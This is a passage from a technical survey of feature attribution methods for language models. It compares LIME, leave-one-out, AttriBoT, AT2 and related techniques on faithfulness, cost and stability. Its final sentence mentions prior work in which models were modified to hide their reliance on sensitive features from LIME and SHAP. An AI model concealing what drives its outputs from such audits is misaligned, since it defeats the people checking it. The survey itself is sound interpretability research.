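where $\bar f$ is the average output over all the other candidates. BERT gave "stepping" in "stepping stone" a probability of 0.98, so the word's score can't be above 0.02, however much the classifier relies on it. (Log-odds can stretch this difference when the classifier is nearly certain.) The problem is common, since BERT's top guess was the missing word 49% to 65% of the time.

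The low score for "hot" can't be a faithful account of the classifier, because it hardly depends on the classifier's weights. The word may add nothing once the reader has seen "air balloons", but the score reflects that because of BERT, not the classifier.

Filling in the missing words did help LIME, which damages the text much more. Pham and colleagues filled every gap in LIME's masks with BERT's best guess. The resulting scores were slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME's on the retraining tests, whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the words were removed, but they agreed slightly less with human highlights.

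BERT's guesses should also be least reliable when half the words are missing. For that reason, Kim and colleagues removed no more than a fifth of the text in their own test. LIME still improved, which suggests that even inaccurate replacements are better than none when many words are missing. For leave-one-out, deletion is simpler and did at least as well.

### Scoring removal methods by more removal

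The bias that Pham and colleagues found is one case of a wider problem. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed by removing words and measuring how the output changes, and most of the methods being tested produce their scores the same way. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why anyone who trusts such a measure doesn't search directly for the explanation that scores best on it.

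They did this with beam search. The search starts by trying each word as the most important one and keeps the most promising choices. It then tries every remaining word in second place, again keeps the best partial rankings, and goes on until it has ranked all the words. The measure was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of top words. On film-review sentences, with a RoBERTa classifier, the results were:

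| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Beam search was also slightly faster than LIME. Zhou and Shah found little sign that it scores well by exploiting quirks of the measure or the model. Its rankings still did best on both measures after they added random noise that swapped many words around. Flipping the classifier's decision required removing 25% of the words in beam search's order, compared with 28% in LIME's. On planted-answer tests, where a method can't optimise the measure because it has no access to the answer, beam search was about as good as the others. It was perfect when the planted evidence was a single word, but behind LIME and leave-one-out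 on one test with planted sentences.

The noise and decision-flip checks also use removal, so they could all give misleading results if a model behaves strangely on fragments. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best one. With the same number of runs, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Ordinary models gave much better scores than models trained on damaged text, so some of that success must come from strange behavior on fragments.

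Zhou and Shah argue more generally that any attribution method can be turned into a measure on which it comes top, for example by grading other methods on how close their scores are to its own. A win on a measure is therefore only as convincing as the separate case for that measure. They also found that random rankings scored best on a published measure under which the output should rise steadily as one adds words from least to most important.

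The same pattern appears in tests of context attribution for current models. Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three open models and three datasets. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which is expected because it fits a regression to random masks. AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, came first on both Qwen models when the test measured the effect of removing only the highest-scoring source.

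Another bias comes from how much text each method leaves in place. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, rather than keeping a fixed number of top words. A word that scores 0.8 stays 80% of the time, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then beat integrated gradients on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

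Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, two words with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would be kept 70% of the time on average. Squaring the scores to 0.64 and 0.36 lowers the average to 50% and preserves their order. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

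With equal shares, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. But for comprehensiveness on Llama, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods, and most methods beat random scores only when the share was above about half. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the test inputs more natural, because it removes words by zeroing their embeddings. Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may differ from real text. Ordinary comprehensiveness with a fixed number of words doesn't need this correction, because every method removes the same amount.

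### When the model already knew the answer

A large language model's answer can also stay the same after words are removed because the model may have learned the answer in training or be able to guess it, as ChatGPT did with film reviews that had lost their key words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for self-explanations, in which a model describes why it gave an answer. Researchers often test a self-explanation by removing the words it mentions, but the answer may not change if the model learned it in training.

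Removing a word can also make it seem more important than it is. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text may cause a model to refuse, and that removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. If a garbled prompt would make a chatbot ask for clarification, the probability of its original response falls, and the method attributes that drop to the importance of the missing word.

Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity documents and scoring supporting passages before and after. Each question came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents that were new to the models. The agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. For the three methods that measure changes in the response's probability, the scores also tended to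 fall once the model had learned the material.

Next they checked whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from new ones, using only questions that a model had learned to answer without any passages. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a harsh test because it labels passages by whether the model had trained on them, not by whether the model used them, and a new passage that doesn't help with the question deserves a low score too. Fine-tuning may also change a model's rankings for reasons other than new knowledge. Testing a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would measure that effect.

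The best reply is that the model didn't need the removed text, and a low score correctly reflects this. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about self-explanations. If an answer stays the same without the words that an explanation lists as decisive, the explanation was wrong about what the answer depended on.

This reply settles whether the text was necessary, but not whether the model used it. The model's memory is in effect a second copy of the passage that nobody can remove, and the score can't show which copy the model used. A passage with a low score may still be the best evidence that the answer is true, so someone checking the answer should not discard it because of its score.

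Asking the question with no documents helps to interpret a set of low scores, just as deleting a whole reasoning trace would. To test whether the model uses a particular passage, one can change the fact in it instead of removing it. If the model repeats the changed fact, it took its answer from the passage, at least in the altered version. This test also avoids broken sentences.

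## Cost, access and repeatability

For a text of 100 features, the cheapest attribution method makes two passes through the model and the most expensive makes about 20,000:

| Method | Passes through the model | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | The slope at the full text |
| Integrated gradients | A few dozen of each | Scores that add up, with less trouble from saturation |
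| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward | Estimated average effects, if few features matter |
| Leave-one-out | 101 forward | The exact effect of each single removal |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 forward | Interactions, if large ones contain smaller ones |
| LIME | 5,000 forward by default | Average effects, weighted towards nearly complete texts |
| SPEX | About 20,000 forward | Interactions, without that extra assumption |

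Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ran ContextCite with 32 to 256 masks in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masks, where $n$ is the number of features, and the SPEX figure also comes from them. As texts get longer, the number of passes grows at different rates. With 1,000 features, a gradient still takes two passes, but leave-one-out takes 1,001 and ProxySPEX takes about 20,000 to 80,000. LIME's default stays at 5,000, so each score is based on less evidence as the number of features grows.

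Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B and found that a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass, so gradient times input takes about as long as five removals. It also needs more memory.

Nearly all the removals in the table can run in parallel, because each method chooses its masks before the model returns any outputs. With enough hardware, leave-one-out on 100 features takes little longer than a single call, though the user still pays for 101 calls. Beam search can't run this way, because each step depends on the results of the last.

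Fitting the surrogate takes time too. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX, but Butler and colleagues found it only about three times faster on a small sentiment classifier and five times faster on an image-captioning task. The speedup should be greater with larger models, where the calls take up more of the total time.

Calls are slowest when the model has to write an answer, because it generates one token at a time. In a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write an answer for every mask, and each LIME explanation of a ChatGPT verdict took about 20 minutes with an average of only 183 calls. At that speed, LIME's default number of calls would take about nine hours. Scoring a fixed response is much faster because the model can process all its tokens in one pass.

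### Making leave-one-out cheaper

A longer text needs more leave-one-out calls, and each call takes longer, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce this computation.

One way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier results. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for a sentence depends only on the text up to that point. If sentence 60 is removed, the results for the first 59 sentences are still valid. Reusing them halves the work in theory. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 times, and rounding changed the scores only slightly.

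Testing large blocks first saves more computation. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. One can remove each paragraph in turn, then remove single sentences from a shortened document containing only the two highest-scoring paragraphs. This takes about a seventh of the computation needed to test all 100 sentences in the full document.

The shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But if two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score low, and the method may discard them before it tests any sentences. If it discards only one, the other becomes the sole source of the fact, and its sentences score higher than they would in the full document.

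The largest saving comes from using a smaller model to score the response that the large model wrote. Across HotpotQA sentences, leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-weight Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-weight model, and scores from a 1-billion-weight model correlated at 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model to shortlist sentences and the large one to score them. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-weight model included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores.

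Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that explaining a response takes about a thirtieth of the time it takes to generate it. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by how well AttriBoT identified the sentences with the highest exact leave-one-out scores, so their results can't show whether leave-one-out is the right method. AttriBoT also beat ContextCite on this measure with the same amount of computation, but ContextCite isn't designed to match leave-one-out.

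### Estimating removals from derivatives

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw et al., November 2026) proved that the number of evaluations need not grow with the length of the text if the model's output meets a condition called stability.

Their method lets a feature be partly removed. Each feature has a removal level from 0 (present) to 1 (gone), and the attention that other words pay to it shrinks as the level rises. The output becomes a smooth function $\phi$ of these levels, so a Taylor expansion around the full text gives

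$$\phi(\text{without } i) = \phi(\text{full text}) + G_i + A_{ii} + \dots$$

Here $G_i$ is the slope for feature $i$, which comes from an ordinary backward pass. $A_{ii}$ is the curvature, which gradient attribution misses when the output has levelled off.

The difficulty is that $A_{ii}$ sits on the diagonal of a table with a row and a column for every feature. For 1,000 features, the table has a million entries. But a single evaluation can give the product of the whole table with any chosen vector. Suppose the vector $r$ has entries that are randomly +1 or −1. Then

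$$r_i\,(Ar)_i = A_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, r_i r_j .$$

The terms in the sum are positive as often as negative, so they tend to cancel over several random vectors, which leaves $A_{ii}$. Each evaluation therefore gives a rough estimate for every feature at once. (The published method uses random complex numbers, which also work for the higher-order terms.)

The noise in these estimates comes from the entries $A_{ij}$, which measure interactions between features. The method also estimates how noisy each feature's result is and removes the noisiest features directly.

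Stability limits how large all these terms can be. Let $T_1$ hold the slopes, $T_2$ the table $A$, and $T_k$ the terms of order $k$. The proof needs

$$\lVert T_k \rVert \le \frac{\alpha}{4^k},$$

where $\lVert T_k \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $\alpha$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the text. For the slopes, this means that their squares can't add up to more than $\alpha^2/16$, however many words there are. A very long text in which every word had a sizeable effect would break the assumption. The limit on interactions is tighter still, so only a few features can have very noisy estimates.

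The number of evaluations needed to estimate every leave-one-out value to within $\varepsilon\alpha$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. With the constants in the proof, an error of $\alpha/16$ with 99% reliability takes about 19,500 evaluations. The method is therefore guaranteed to save calls only on texts with more features than that, and each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary call. The method may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

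Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They considered outputs that consist only of curvature, with a random table $A$. Each evaluation gives little more than the product of $A$ with one or two vectors. After too few evaluations, many diagonal entries are still uncertain, and at least one estimate is likely to be far off. The bound applies to any method that learns about the model only through such evaluations, but a method that used the network's internal structure might need fewer.

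Liaw and colleagues ran their experiment on only one prompt, which gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short passages and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. One passage said that it turns blue, and removing that passage lowered the response's log-probability the most. They scored that passage directly and used the new method for the other 11. The Taylor terms got smaller over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier version of the technique.

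The paper calls its experiments "extremely minimal" and says that direct removal may be faster for 12 passages. The stability test didn't cover the passage that mattered most, which stayed in the prompt throughout. One short prompt also can't show that $\alpha$ stays constant as texts get longer, which is the part of the assumption that makes the method useful.

### Learning to predict removals from attention

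AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the expensive work once for each model. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which calculates how much every token draws on earlier ones. AT2 gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a feature $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the average attention that head $h$ pays to the feature while the model writes the response.

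Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the coefficients by running 32 random masks on each of 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. They chose coefficients so that the total score of the remaining features would track the logit of the response's probability. Explaining a new response then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. Including training, the method uses less compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 explanations at 32 masks each, or 250 at 256 masks each.

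AT2 did about as well as ContextCite using a substantial number of masks, both for answers based on documents and for answers based on a model's own reasoning. Simply averaging the attention heads did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, so the learned coefficients matter. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that users won't have to retrain AT2 for every task. However, they do have to train it for every model. AT2 also can't capture interactions between features, because it gives each feature a single additive score.

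### What the user needs access to

Gradients, AT2 and the method of Liaw and colleagues all need access to the model's internals. Leave-one-out and regression on masks need only its outputs, which is their main advantage for explaining commercial models. The usefulness of these two methods still depends on what the company provides.

Scoring a fixed response requires the probability of every token in it, but many services return probabilities for only the few most likely next tokens. These are often enough for a yes-or-no question. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which equals the difference between the two logits and doesn't require probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. In longer responses, removing a feature may push a token off the list, and its probability is then unknown.

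Some services provide no probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families. Asking the model to write its confidence gives rounded numbers and brings the problems that Huang and colleagues had with ChatGPT. If the service samples its answers at random, one can instead repeat the question and count how often each answer appears, but this takes many calls. When the probability is near 0.9, measuring the difference in probability between two texts with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,800 answers per text. Leave-one-out on 100 words would therefore need about 180,000 calls.

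Regression uses noisy answers more efficiently. With uniform masks, each word is present in about half of them, so every answer helps to estimate every word's score. If there are many more masks than words, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of masks and $\sigma$ is the typical error of the surrogate's predictions. For yes-or-no answers, $\sigma$ is at most about 0.5, so 10,000 masks with one answer each give a standard error of 0.01 for all 100 words. The scores are average effects over half-empty texts, though, and a user who wants to know about the full text may not be able to substitute them.

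### Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one

If a company hides its model's probabilities, researchers can try to explain the model's answers with an open model. Chlenski and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they measured how much of the variation in one model's leave-one-out scores was explained by the other's.

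Removing sentences gave a median $r^2$ of 0.451 and removing words gave 0.168, equivalent to correlations of about 0.67 and 0.41. For sentences, individual pairs of models ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, with the highest value for two versions of Llama 70B. Random variation in the outputs doesn't explain the disagreement, because repeated runs gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913.

The models' answers agreed more than their explanations did, with a median $r^2$ of 0.718. Much of this was because most models could tell a "yes" question from a "no" question. Among questions with the same correct answer, the two kinds of agreement were similar. When both models answered correctly, their leave-one-out scores agreed more than their confidence did. Two models that give the same answers may therefore rely on different sentences, so a user has to check their explanations separately.

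Open models were much better stand-ins for closed ones when one sentence clearly supported the answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. On the third of questions with the strongest support from a single sentence, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for picking a sentence at random and 63% for picking the one that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in the answer did not predict when it would be a good stand-in.

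This may help explain why AttriBoT's small models did so well. A HotpotQA answer usually depends on a few sentences that any competent model would use. AttriBoT also had the small model score the large model's exact response, and both models belonged to the same family.

Comparing attention patterns is a poor way to check whether a stand-in model is suitable. Average attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but they explained almost none of the variation in other models' leave-one-out scores (0.002). AT2 gets better results from attention because it learns which heads to use.

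Stand-ins would be most useful for closed models that don't report probabilities, but the evidence for using them there is weakest. Chlenski and colleagues could check stand-ins only against closed models that do report probabilities, and a user can run leave-one-out directly on those. For the others, one could at least remove the sentences that the stand-in ranks highest and see whether the closed model changes its answer.

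### How much the scores vary

Unlike leave-one-out scores, LIME's scores depend on which masks it randomly draws. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off. Using fewer masks makes LIME faster, since model calls take up most of its running time, but it also makes repeated runs less consistent.

The standard error formula helps explain why scores vary between runs. If the words' effects added up exactly and the output had no noise, $\sigma$ would be zero, and any large enough set of masks would give the same scores. Differences between runs therefore come partly from interactions between words. With uniform masks and a typical prediction error $\sigma$ of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.004 with 5,000 masks and 0.013 with 500. With 500 masks, two words whose scores differ by 0.01 could easily swap places from one run to the next.

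Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers. They varied only the number of masks, between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets of shorter texts, and 71.5% on long film reviews. On the reviews, small changes in the number of masks had large effects when the number was below 4,000.

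These figures probably include random variation between draws as well as the effect of changing the number of masks. The 5,000-mask explanation is also approximate, so another run with 5,000 masks would differ from it too. Burger and colleagues do not identify the source of the instability.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of masks grows, but the number their proof requires is too large to show how many are enough in practice. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in the text, so doubling the distinct words multiplies the required number of masks by 512. It also includes the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth of $\nu = 0.25$.

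Users have to repeat the explanation and see what changes. *S-LIME* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from tabular medical data, where even the three most important features changed order between runs. It adds that LASSO can make the problem worse by selecting irrelevant features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME 100 times on one newsgroup post and recorded how often each word was among the three selected. Readers would learn more from those frequencies than from a single list. Fixing the random seed makes the list reproducible but doesn't remove the sampling error.

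Using more masks doesn't help choose a bandwidth, because each bandwidth gives its own set of word scores. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five bandwidths. On film reviews, LIME's faithfulness score ranged from 67 to 79, with 74 at the default. On a hate-speech dataset, it ranged only from 77.9 to 80.6, and the default did worst. The best bandwidth differed between the two datasets, so tuning it on one dataset may not help on another.

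### Limits on how far removal scores can move

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how far exact removal scores can move when the model or its input changes slightly. If an update changes a model's probability by at most 0.01 on the original text and every masked version, a leave-one-out score can change by at most 0.02, because it is the difference between two of these probabilities. Shapley values and equal-weight averages have the same limit, because they are averages of such differences. A compressed copy of a model should therefore have similar scores, as long as its outputs stay close to the model's on both the original and masked texts.

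The methods differ in robustness if one instead limits the total squared change over all masks. Leave-one-out is then the least robust, because all the change might fall on the few masks it uses. Averaging over all masks with equal weight is the most robust.

For changes to the input, the limit depends on how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. This rate is hard to compute for a realistic network, and Lin and colleagues say their limits are often far too conservative. They tested the limits on tables and images, but not on text.

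Replacing a removed feature with realistic values can make scores more sensitive to small changes in the input, because the likely replacements change too. But it guarantees the same scores for two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Fixed placeholders don't provide this guarantee, because they can create unrealistic inputs to which the models may react differently. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers exploited this weakness by modifying models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.
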